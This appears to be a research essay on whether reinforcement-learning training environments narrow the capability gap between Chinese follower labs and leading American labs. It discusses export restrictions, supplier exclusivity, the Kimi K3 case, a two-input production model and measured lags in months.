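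China may restrict data too. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of their key training data abroad. Beijing could do this and still follow the National Data Administration's plan to share datasets internationally, by sharing ordinary data and keeping the most valuable at home. The leading American labs buy mainly from American suppliers, so they would probably lose little. Chinese labs might lose more if the limits stopped them from sending foreign suppliers examples of their models' mistakes.

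### What a ban would deny, and for how long

No country has tried a ban like this, so the times in the table are rough judgements based on what each kind of environment takes to build.

| Kind of environment | Likely replacement | How long a ban might deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes and command-line work | public code, open collections, generated tasks | hardly at all |
| Mathematics, scheduling and booking | tasks that programs or models generate | hardly at all |
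| Copies of common office software | in-house copies, Chinese suppliers | months |
| Expert tasks in Chinese law, medicine or finance | Chinese professionals | a year or so, until quality improves |
| Expert tasks in American professional practice | foreign suppliers, experts hired directly | several years, at least in part |
| Workplaces built from American firms' private records | records from other countries, leaks | several years |
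| Custom work on one model's weaknesses | in-house teams | until Chinese suppliers have similar experience |

The clearest known sale, of Mercor's software-engineering environments to Alibaba, involved the kind of environment that a lab can most easily replace. Alibaba presumably thought they were better than its own or quicker to get, so losing them would set it back somewhat. But Chinese labs have already shown they can make coding tasks in very large numbers.

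Professional tasks are different. For one set of simulated firms, 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience each worked five to ten days for Mercor, a total of about 1,300 to 2,600 working days. A Chinese company could easily afford that much labour, but it would have more trouble finding people who, like Mercor's experts, have worked inside an American investment bank or law firm.

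Whether a follower needs that knowledge depends partly on its customers. A lab that sells mostly in China can train on Chinese accounts and contracts, but one that wants American companies to use its model needs the knowledge more. Some of the skill may still carry over from one country's office work to another's, since He and colleagues found that models learn a lot from many kinds of unfamiliar settings.

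A government could also restrict only the most dangerous environments. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk suggested that environments for cybersecurity or biology might have both military and civilian uses, but did not establish that American suppliers had sold any to Chinese labs. A narrow ban would interfere less with ordinary trade and give officials fewer products to monitor. But Xiaomi already makes security tasks from a public collection of software vulnerabilities, so the ban would still leave trailing labs with plenty of cybersecurity tasks to train on.

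## Does a shortage of environments favour the leader or the follower?

A shortage of environments probably favours the follower in fields where the leader has already shown what a model can learn, and the leader in fields that need private data, expensive experiments or a partner's cooperation. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which developers preferred to every leading American model for coding the front end, the part of a website that users see. Training environments probably contributed a lot to this result, but distillation and the model's size may have as well.

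In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI proposed judging anything that is supposed to help labs with little compute by whether it helps them much more than it helps labs with plenty. If a new method makes both sides twice as efficient, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold. Epoch AI applied this test to inventing new methods, copying the leaders' methods and distillation, and only distillation clearly passed. The essay did not consider environments separately.

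However, a shortage of tasks can shrink the capability gap without passing this test. If two labs train the same model on the same tasks and both get close to the ceiling on Khatri and colleagues' curve, the leader's extra compute adds little capability, even though the compute ratio hasn't changed. A shortage that affects both labs equally therefore helps the follower. The leader can escape the shortage by finding useful tasks that the follower can't get.

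### The leader's private sources of tasks

Leaders can pay suppliers not to sell to anyone else. Anthropic often gives new environment companies exclusive contracts and sometimes advises them on how to build environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. Most of these companies have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, so one contract may take up most of what a supplier can produce. The follower loses access to that supplier, but it can pay another company for environments that teach the same skill. Exclusive rights are therefore worth much more when few suppliers can do the work than when many can, as with a copy of a food-delivery website.

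Partnerships with software companies are harder to copy, because a company knows its own product better than an outside builder does. Barber and Denain cite Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's with the online-shopping company Shopify and the payments company Stripe. They don't know the terms but think such partners often help create environments or tasks. Amazon, by contrast, blocks most agents from its site and has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. Kourabi and Patel expect other large platforms to restrict access too, and report that OpenAI was negotiating with Amazon. A follower with few users has less to offer in such negotiations.

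Even so, a follower can do well on business software without these partners. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 led all other models on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automated work across business applications, with a score of 53%. Either good copies of the software are enough for such tasks, or K3 learned the skill from other environments.

Records of how people use a model show which tasks matter and where the model fails. Google has the most such records through its office software, but followers have users too. Moonshot AI's announcement of its model, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes internal tests of office work based on problems that recur in users' sessions. But a lab needs compute to serve the people who produce these records. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it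 was short of compute. The leader's advantage in usage records is therefore partly an advantage in compute.

A lab's own research is another private source of environments. Engineers can turn a slow program, a failed training run or an experiment with a known result into a task for a model. Barber and Denain say that labs build environments themselves partly because they have expertise in AI research and partly because they want to keep their training priorities secret. Followers have research problems too. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors.

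A lab can easily measure whether a kernel runs faster, but to check whether a new training method works at scale, it has to train a model. A lab with ten times the compute can therefore verify many more tasks like this. Such tasks may be the leader's most important private source of environments, because a model that gets better at AI research can help improve the next model. Epoch AI expects leaders to gain from running more copies of better models on their own research, and thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stays the same.

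The leader can also use its strongest model to write tasks, search for leaks and judge attempts before anyone else can use that model. Epoch AI warns that leaders could keep their best models to themselves or to selected customers. For ordinary tasks, a follower can manage without those models. DeepSeek's model wrote tasks that it rarely solved, and open-weight judges nearly matched GPT-5 when they graded a small model's answers. But as a follower approaches the frontier, it needs a judge that can find mistakes in frontier-level work, and the leader's unreleased model may be the only one that can.

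### What works in the follower's favour

Labour is cheaper for Chinese followers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A team that builds environments in-house may therefore cost DeepSeek about half as much as it would cost those two labs. But leaders can use cheap labour too, since their suppliers hire developers overseas to copy websites. The saving gives followers an advantage only when leaders can't easily hire the same people. Epoch AI also suspects that higher pay brings leaders better researchers.

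A follower can also see from the leader's products which skills a model can learn. The leader has to find this out by trying many kinds of task and paying for the ones that don't work. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

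This advantage passes Epoch AI's test better than most, because a lab that is behind has more to copy, although leaders also read followers' papers and can study their open models. The follower still has to work out which tasks and verifiers produced the skill, because it can't see them in the leader's product. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so watching the leaders has not spared them most of the compute that research requires. Even a lab that immediately knew how to copy a new model might need three months to train its own, while the leader continued to improve.

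Leaders and followers can both use non-exclusive packages and public collections of environments, but a follower with few tasks gains more from them than a leader that already has better ones. A follower that buys a standard package also avoids paying for the supplier's early mistakes, because earlier customers have often paid for much of the package's development and found some of its faults.

Prime Intellect, a small lab, post-trained a pretrained model made by Zhipu AI and released the result with all the environments it used. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* gives a score of 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, which is 8% better than Zhipu AI's own post-trained version. The model also beat some open models over six times its size on reasoning and agent tests. These rivals were other followers' models, so the comparison is better evidence that one follower can overtake another than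 that a follower can catch a leader.

### Who can afford the same tasks?

A task costs the same to make whether a lab uses it in a small training run or a large one, which puts a lab with a small budget at a disadvantage. A suite of 100,000 tasks at $1,000 each costs $100 million, which is 1% of a leader's $10 billion compute budget but 10% of a follower's $1 billion one. If the follower buys similar tasks without exclusive rights at a quarter of the price, the cost falls to 2.5% of its budget. These figures are illustrative, and no lab has published such a budget, but the discount is in line with what suppliers charge for exclusivity.

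The table shows how much this affects the compute ratio. It assumes that each lab pays for tasks out of its compute budget, that the ratio would otherwise be ten, and that the leader always pays $1,000 per task.

| What the follower buys | Cost | Share of its $1 billion | Compute ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tasks at $1,000 | $100 million | 10% | 11.0 |
| 100,000 tasks at $250 | $25 million | 2.5% | 10.2 |
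| 1 million tasks at $250 | $250 million | 25% | 12.0 |
| 1 million tasks at $1,000 | $1 billion | 100% | no compute left |

The fixed cost of the smaller suite adds little to the follower's tenfold disadvantage in compute, raising the ratio from 10 to only 11 even at full price. To buy the larger suite, the leader gives up a tenth of its compute. The follower can't afford the full price, so it has to share environments, generate them or do without.

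A follower may also need fewer tasks. Under a rule that He and colleagues fitted to small models, a lab with ten times the compute needs only 1.9 times as many tasks. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then need about 53,000 tasks if the leader needs 100,000. At the shared price, these would cost about $13 million, or 1.3% of the follower's budget.

The cost of environments recurs because a lab has to replace the tasks its models master. A leader can usually recover this cost more easily because it sells the improved model to more customers, which may be why it will pay extra to keep a task from its rivals. These fixed costs therefore favour the leader, but only weakly unless task suites become very large or each task becomes very expensive.

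### The dispute over Kimi K3

K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The evaluation company Arena asks developers to choose between two web pages without telling them which model made which. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model. K3 scored 1,679 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1,631) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1,618), according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. If Arena's points follow the usual Elo scale, developers would choose K3's page over Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

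K3 did less well elsewhere. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' work in finance, law, health care and other professions, K3 scored 1,668 and Fable 5 scored 1,760, so judges would prefer K3's work about 37% of the time. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, K3 solved only about 39% of the problems. Moonshot AI acknowledges that K3 trails both American models overall and that users will notice the difference.

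The AI researchers Delip Rao and Chris Paxton call environments a leveller, which would mean that they help labs with less compute compete. Dagher calls them an American asset that American companies built with American professionals and then sold to China. Both views imply that environments help followers a great deal. A US ban on sales could remove much of that help if a follower such as Moonshot depends on American suppliers, but the help would survive if Moonshot can make its own environments.

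Dagher doesn't show that Moonshot trained K3 on American environments. He cites Kourabi and Patel, who wrote six months before K3 came out and believed that Surge's environments had helped an earlier model, K2 Thinking. A Chinese supplier said that Moonshot rarely buys outside data, which makes such training less likely.

The size of Moonshot's training system also suggests that it made most of its environments itself. According to 许 (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停*, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated temporary computers in which a model works, during training and testing. It started them from 1.5 million different images, which are templates with particular software installed. If Moonshot had bought one task for each image at $200, the lowest price that Barber and Denain heard, it would have spent $300 million, although an image is not the same as a task. Moonshot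 probably generated most of the images automatically, perhaps from public code. It could still have bought a few thousand expert tasks that were important despite their small number.

A sandbox can spend up to 98% of its time waiting for the model's next instruction. Moonshot's software pauses the sandbox while it waits, frees its memory and processor for other sandboxes, and restores it in as little as 49 milliseconds. Moonshot released this software publicly, but not all of its training data or the reward models that scored K3's attempts. Leaders and followers can therefore both run environments more efficiently, which leaves the ratio between their compute unchanged. The tasks and scoring remain private, as they do at the leading American labs.

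### Why was K3 so good at front-end coding?

Web pages are well suited to reinforcement learning. A lab can easily generate requests for pages, open each finished page in a browser, and have a program or a vision model check it. The lab doesn't need confidential records from a bank or hospital. Moonshot AI emphasises that K3 can alternate between writing code and looking at screenshots of the result. GenAI Assembling says that Moonshot trained nine specialist models with reinforcement learning, covering general, agent and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one. Neither account gives the number of front-end tasks or how much K3 improved by training on them.

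Other Chinese labs were working on the same skill. For *MiMo-V2-Flash*, Xiaomi built synthetic web-development tasks based on real material, with a verifier that could judge images as well as text. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax generated requests for complete applications from patterns that experts designed. The experts noticed that the model overused template-like gradient backgrounds, so MiniMax wrote design guidelines to discourage this. A follower doesn't need many experts for this kind of correction, because one person's observation can change thousands of generated tasks.

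*WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what such training can achieve. The team, several of whom worked on the project as interns at Zhipu AI, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in one environment for building websites. The model was about a hundredth the size of K3. It could edit files, run the site and inspect it in a browser. After each rollout, a separate verifier built the site and scored it against a weighted checklist of the task's requirements. A site that failed to build or display scored zero. A vision model judged qualities that a program couldn't check directly.

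Building a site takes many steps, and a single score at the end doesn't show which of them helped. Dou and colleagues therefore measured how much of the required content the site had at several points in the rollout. They gave more credit to stages that added content and less to stages that broke something, while keeping the rollout's average credit the same.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
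|---|---|---|---|
| Webdev-Bench | 64.8 | 72.8 | 65.1 |
| Vision2Web | 41.1 | 62.4 | 62.5 |

A small model thus matched or beat a much more expensive American model in one field. But Dou and colleagues created Webdev-Bench themselves, and it has only 40 tasks. They did not test Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they ran every model in the same agent framework, which may have suited their own model best.

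The gain on Vision2Web came mainly from finishing more sites. The share of projects that the model delivered in working order rose from 48.5% to 80.3%, and every undelivered project counted as zero. Among delivered projects, the average score fell from about 85 to 78, presumably because the model now finished harder ones too. Delivering more working sites doesn't explain why developers would prefer K3's pages to working pages from Fable 5, so better visual judgement or taste must account for some of that preference.

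The White House explains K3 differently. On 22 July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and of getting access to restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Distillation could have brought K3 close to Fable 5 in many fields, but a distilled model seldom beats the model it learned from without some other source of improvement. If Moonshot did distil Fable, reinforcement learning on web pages could still have provided that further improvement in front-end coding.

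K3's size must have helped too. Moonshot says that changes to the architecture, training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. But a better pretrained model should help in nearly every field, so this doesn't explain why front-end coding stood out. A general shortage of environments can't easily explain K3's weakness in mathematics either, because mathematics tasks are usually easy to make, although problems as hard as those on FrontierMath are scarce.

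Moonshot's next release, K3.1 Pro, adds some evidence for the role of post-training. Announced in October, it is a further post-trained version of K3. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports particularly large gains on work that requires repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. Models practise these skills in environments, though Moonshot could also have used other methods. Overall, the evidence suggests that environments probably contributed a good deal to K3's front-end coding, but it doesn't show how much they contributed relative to distillation and pretraining.

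### Catching up and opening new domains

In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert attributes the success of DeepSeek-R1 to a Chinese lab moving to reasoning models unusually quickly, but he sees K3 as the result of scaling up known inputs, including data, algorithms, tools and environments. Front-end coding was a known field because leading labs had already shown that models could do it, and anyone could see what a good page looked like.

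Most of the follower's advantages apply in fields where another lab has gone first. A follower can copy a skill only after someone has demonstrated it, and suppliers rarely offer standard packages before a first customer has asked for the work. Cheap labour helps in any field, but it is easier to use well when the lab knows what to build. These advantages support Rao and Paxton's view in fields where the follower can generate the tasks, and partly support Dagher's view in fields where it needs American experts.

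The leader's private sources matter more in new fields, especially those where attempts are expensive. Kourabi and Patel say a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, and a training run with 10,000 such tasks would cost $320 million. That is about 3% of a $10 billion budget but nearly a third of a $1 billion one. The lab would also need robots or technicians to run the experiments. Drug companies already hold large private datasets that could replace some of these experiments, and Kourabi and Patel expect more partnerships between these companies and the leading labs.

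A follower could still open a new field if it chose one that the leaders neglected. Kourabi and Patel point out that labs that train on different experiments will end up with different models, so no lab can lead in every field just by doing more of what it already does. But Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute will generally innovate faster. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed the modern language model, the scaling laws that guide its training, and the first reasoning models.

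How long a leader keeps a new field to itself depends partly on what followers can learn from its product. Once a model builds good web pages, a follower can study the pages and write a verifier for them. If a model learns drug design from a company's unpublished failed experiments, a follower can see the successful drugs but may have to repeat those experiments.

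## How much does a compute ratio still tell us about a capability gap?

A compute ratio gives a rough idea of which labs will lead, but it is a poor predictor of how large the capability gap will be. The best open-weight models, mostly from labs with far less compute than the leaders, trail by three to seven months on most measures. Some companies with plenty of compute have trailed for longer than that. A shortage of environments could explain this, but so could distillation, and we can't separate the two with the available data.

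### A model with two inputs

Economists have a standard formula for production that needs two inputs, where more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. Applied to training a model, it is

Y = [½C^ρ + ½E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is the lab's compute and E is its stock of usable tasks, meaning tasks that are sound, varied and of the right difficulty. Y is the output, an abstract measure of how much useful training the lab gets from both. The units are chosen so that Y = 1 when C = 1 and E = 1.

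The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. At an elasticity of zero, only the scarcer input matters. At 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2CE ÷ (C + E)

Suppose the leader has compute C = 10 and the follower has C = 1. If output at both labs grows threefold a year, the leader is ahead by 12 × log(output ratio) ÷ log(3) months, where the output ratio is the leader's output divided by the follower's.

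| Usable tasks | Output ratio, elasticity 0.5 | Lead in months | Output ratio, elasticity 1 | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs have E = 1 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Both labs have E = 10 | 5.5 | 19 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Leader has 10, follower has 1 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Leader has 1, follower has 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When both labs have few tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, the leader has ten times the compute but only 1.8 times the output, because it has too few tasks to use the rest. Its output can never exceed twice the other lab's, however many processors it buys. A hundredfold compute ratio would give a lead of 7.5 months, only one month more than a tenfold ratio, so we can infer very little about the capability gap from the compute ratio.

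When both labs have plenty of tasks, the leader can use its compute and the lead grows to 19 months. If only the leader has plenty, the follower is short of both compute and tasks, and the output ratio is the full tenfold. At an elasticity of 1, the output ratio is always the square root of the compute ratio, however many tasks the labs share.

Nobody has measured the elasticity, the weights or the labs' stocks of usable tasks, so these numbers only illustrate how the inputs interact. If output grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the leads would shrink from 6.5 and 19 months to 3 and 9.

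The formula also treats tasks and compute as separate, but a lab can use some of its compute to make tasks with its own models. A leader that does this well gets tasks that the follower doesn't have, which moves the two labs from the first row of the table towards the third.

### What past trends attribute to compute

People often use past progress to convert a compute ratio into a lead in months. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in 2025, estimated that a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods) was worth around half a year of progress. At that rate, a tenfold ratio would give a lead of about ten months.

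But labs were also improving their environments during those years. Greenblatt thought a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 came from better environments. An exchange rate estimated from that period therefore overstates the effect of compute, because it includes some of the gains from better environments.

The two-input model shows how large this error could be. If a lab's compute and tasks both grow tenfold, its output also grows tenfold, whatever the elasticity. An analyst who recorded only compute would conclude that ten times the compute gives ten times the output, and would predict a 25-month lead for any lab with a tenfold compute advantage. If the two labs had the same tasks, the lead at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 6.5 or 19 months. The analyst would be right only if the follower also had a tenth of the leader's tasks.

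Greenblatt argued that better environments would help keep progress on its trend, not push it above. He was responding to people who expected progress to jump once labs got good environments. In his view, a steady trend is made up of many advances like this one, and labs are always moving effort from one to another. He thought progress could jump if labs had so far gained little from environments and these were a much better use of resources than anything else, but he saw little public evidence of that.

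Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Reinforcement-learning environments aren't necessarily the reason, because OpenAI's data show that pretraining also began to improve faster in 2026.

Greenblatt's argument implies that if leaders' environments get better every year, a follower has to keep improving its own just to stay the same number of months behind.

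### Comparing compute with scores

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so at least one of the two had less than a twentieth of Anthropic's budget. These total budgets include experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI also estimates the compute used to train individual models, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and lists the estimates beside the models' scores on its index.

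| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B came out in the same month. Grok 4 apparently used about a hundred times as much compute as Qwen3-235B but scored only 1.6 points higher, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of the compute.

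GPT-5's advantage over Qwen3-235B looks more like an effect of compute. OpenAI used about 14 times as much compute, and GPT-5 scored 4.2 points higher on the index. The highest score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year, so this is a lead of nearly four months. Greenblatt's exchange rate would have predicted a lead of 11 months.

Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative and suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. The final training run also accounts for only part of the compute used to develop a model. A leader uses a lot of compute on experiments to find good methods, and a follower that copies those methods can get by with less.

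Models trained with similar amounts of compute also differ considerably in capability. The table's source lists seven models released between May and December 2025 with training compute between 4.0 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their scores range from 140.8 to 146.5, a difference equal to about five months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The later models mostly did better, but Qwen3-235B, from July, scored 4.4 points higher than Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6, from September. Something other than training compute caused that difference, possibly training tasks, distillation, architecture or the quality of the pretraining text.

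The two leading labs also don't rank in order of their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 processors, and Anthropic with somewhat over one million. OpenAI had about 1.4 times as much capacity as Anthropic measured by electrical power, and spent 2.4 times as much on cloud computing that year. At Greenblatt's exchange rate, OpenAI should have been one to four months ahead. A year later, Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the ratio between them may have shrunk by then.

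### How many months behind are followers?

The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis that keeps one scale over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first public closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days since its release. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top open-weight score, 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2 was ahead with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

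| What the test measures | Follower | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | best open-weight models | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | best open-weight models | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General capability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General capability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
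| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | best open-weight models | September 2026 | about 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the organization's estimates, which use several tests. The general lag has stayed at three to four months for over a year.

If the compute ratio stayed constant, the lag would be steady even if compute were the only input, so a steady lag doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the ratio did stay constant. The size of the lag is more informative. If output depended only on compute, and compute grew threefold a year, a tenfold ratio would put followers 25 months behind. Greenblatt's exchange rate would put them ten months behind. The measured lags are shorter than both.

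They are close to the 6.5 months that the two-input model gives when both labs are short of tasks. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because a different growth rate or elasticity would change the prediction by many months. Zhipu AI may also have much less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute. If so, the lag of only six to seven months for its GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity would fit a model in which a ceiling limits the benefit of the leader's extra compute, but it would also fit many other models.

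The size of a gap in time also depends on how people measure it. A lag is the time since a leader released a model with the follower's present score. The time-equivalent lead is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present score. The two are equal only if the follower goes on improving as fast as the leader has.

The lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had already offered the model through its online service on 23 October. Counting from that day, the lag was 52 days. But Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap between what the labs can do may be longer than the gap between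 their public models.

Open-weight rankings also depend on who chooses to publish. Lambert (2026) notes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two new releases from Meta and Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western ones. The strongest American labs mostly keep their models closed, so this doesn't mean American companies couldn't train better ones.

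### Companies with plenty of compute that still trail

Meta trailed for nearly a year despite being one of the richest technology companies, which suggests that compute alone does not decide the capability gap. After its Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, Meta rebuilt its AI team, paid heavily for well-known researchers and spent about $14.3 billion on its stake in the data supplier Scale AI. *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？* (刘, 2026) describes the result, the Muse Wonder models of October 2026. The stronger model scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's main index, two points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and three above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

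Less than two weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55. Meta's model scored one point higher, but Meta expected to invest $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, far more than Moonshot can afford. Much of that investment goes to Meta's advertising business and to data centres that weren't ready in time for the model. Epoch AI finds it hard to tell how much compute Meta's AI lab gets, but the lab surely had many times as much as Moonshot.

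Meta's slow recovery also suggests that the two-input model is missing an important input. By mid-2025 the company had a lot of compute and a large stake in a data supplier, but it took more than another year to catch up. Mark Zuckerberg attributes the new models' success partly to a small team of very strong researchers, each with a lot of compute. If skill is a third input, some of the apparent shortage of tasks may be a shortage of people who know which tasks to use.

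Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, used far more training compute for Grok 4 than OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower. A year later, Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Musk predicted that the next version would overtake every current model after more training on SpaceX's own data. Meanwhile, SpaceX was renting out computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, for $26 billion a year according to SemiAnalysis. Anthropic and Google may have been able to get more out of the extra processors than SpaceX could, because they had better tasks, better methods or more customers, though SpaceX may also have simply wanted the money.

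Google's position also changed quickly. SemiAnalysis wrote in mid-2026 that the company had faded dramatically since Gemini 3 Pro, but by October Gemini 4 Argon had brought it back to the front group. Amazon owns some of the world's largest data centres, yet its Ergo model still trails by six months, about twice as long as Moonshot's model.

Among labs behind the frontier, those with a lot of compute seem to get closer to it than those with little, once they have fixed their other problems. In Epoch AI's scores from April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark had 155.1 points, about three behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 158.2. The best three Chinese models of that month, from Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, had between 149.9 and 151.6, which put them seven or eight points behind GPT-5.5.

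Complementary inputs would produce this pattern. At an elasticity of 0.5, raising the stock of usable tasks from 1 to 10 multiplies output by 5.5 for the lab with C = 10, but by only 1.8 for the lab with C = 1. A company that already has the processors can therefore advance very fast once it finds good tasks, while a lab without them gains much less from the same tasks.

### Are gaps smaller where verifiers are cheap?

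Followers may be closest to the frontier in fields where a program can check the work, because they can make tasks there without experts or private records. Some results fit this pattern. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. On professional work in finance, law and health care, which is much harder to check, the earlier Kimi K3 was clearly behind Claude Fable 5.

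Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than they do in general, even though a program can easily check whether an attack on a piece of software worked and public collections contain tens of thousands of known vulnerabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

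Mathematics is another exception, since K3 was weak on the hardest problems even though answers are easy to check. And K3 came first in front-end coding, where the final judgement is partly a matter of taste.

| Field | How easily a program can check the work | Position of the best follower |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | easily | almost level |
| Cybersecurity | easily | 4 to 7 months behind |
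| Very hard mathematics | easily, if the answer is short | weak |
| Web pages | partly | ahead in developers' votes |
| Professional documents | with difficulty | behind |

In the two-input model, cheap verifiers give every lab more tasks, including the leader, which may be why the expectation fails. If both labs were short of tasks, the leader can now use compute that was of little value before, and at an elasticity of 0.5 its lead grows from 6.5 to 19 months. The lead shrinks, from 25 months to 19, only if the leader already had the tasks and the follower didn't.

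The compute ratio may matter most in a field with plentiful, checkable tasks. Very hard mathematics could be an example, because a lab has to run many long attempts before one succeeds. In command-line work, extra compute may already add little for the leader.

There are simpler explanations for the lag in cybersecurity. Chinese labs may have given it lower priority, and American labs restrict what their public models will do in this field, which makes the skill harder to distil. A follower's model that is six months behind is still quite capable. When Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study published Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users, the model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

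Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from live use. That feedback acts as the verifier, and only a company that already has many users can collect it easily.

### Why labs still want more chips

Chinese labs badly want more processors, which suggests that followers lack more than tasks. Epoch AI describes two ways for them to get around American export controls, smuggling chips and renting them through the cloud. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which helps explain the demand.

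With fewer chips, a lab would probably also take longer to train each new model. Moonshot's major releases come about six months apart, judging by Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. Suppose losing access to Nvidia chips doubled that interval to a year.

Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were just as close to the leaders at release. K3 was 95 days behind when it was released. If Moonshot then released nothing for six months while the leaders kept improving, its lag would reach about nine months before the next model. With a year between releases, it would reach about 15 months. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro reduce these figures, and other followers might release something better in the meantime. If a lab's release schedule did depend this much on processors, environments could hardly be its main shortage.

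A shortage of tasks and a need for chips can exist together, however. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling a lab's compute has these effects:

| Lab | Gain in output if E = 1 | Gain in output if E = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower, from C = 1 to C = 2 | 33% | 83% |
| Leader, from C = 10 to C = 20 | 5% | 33% |

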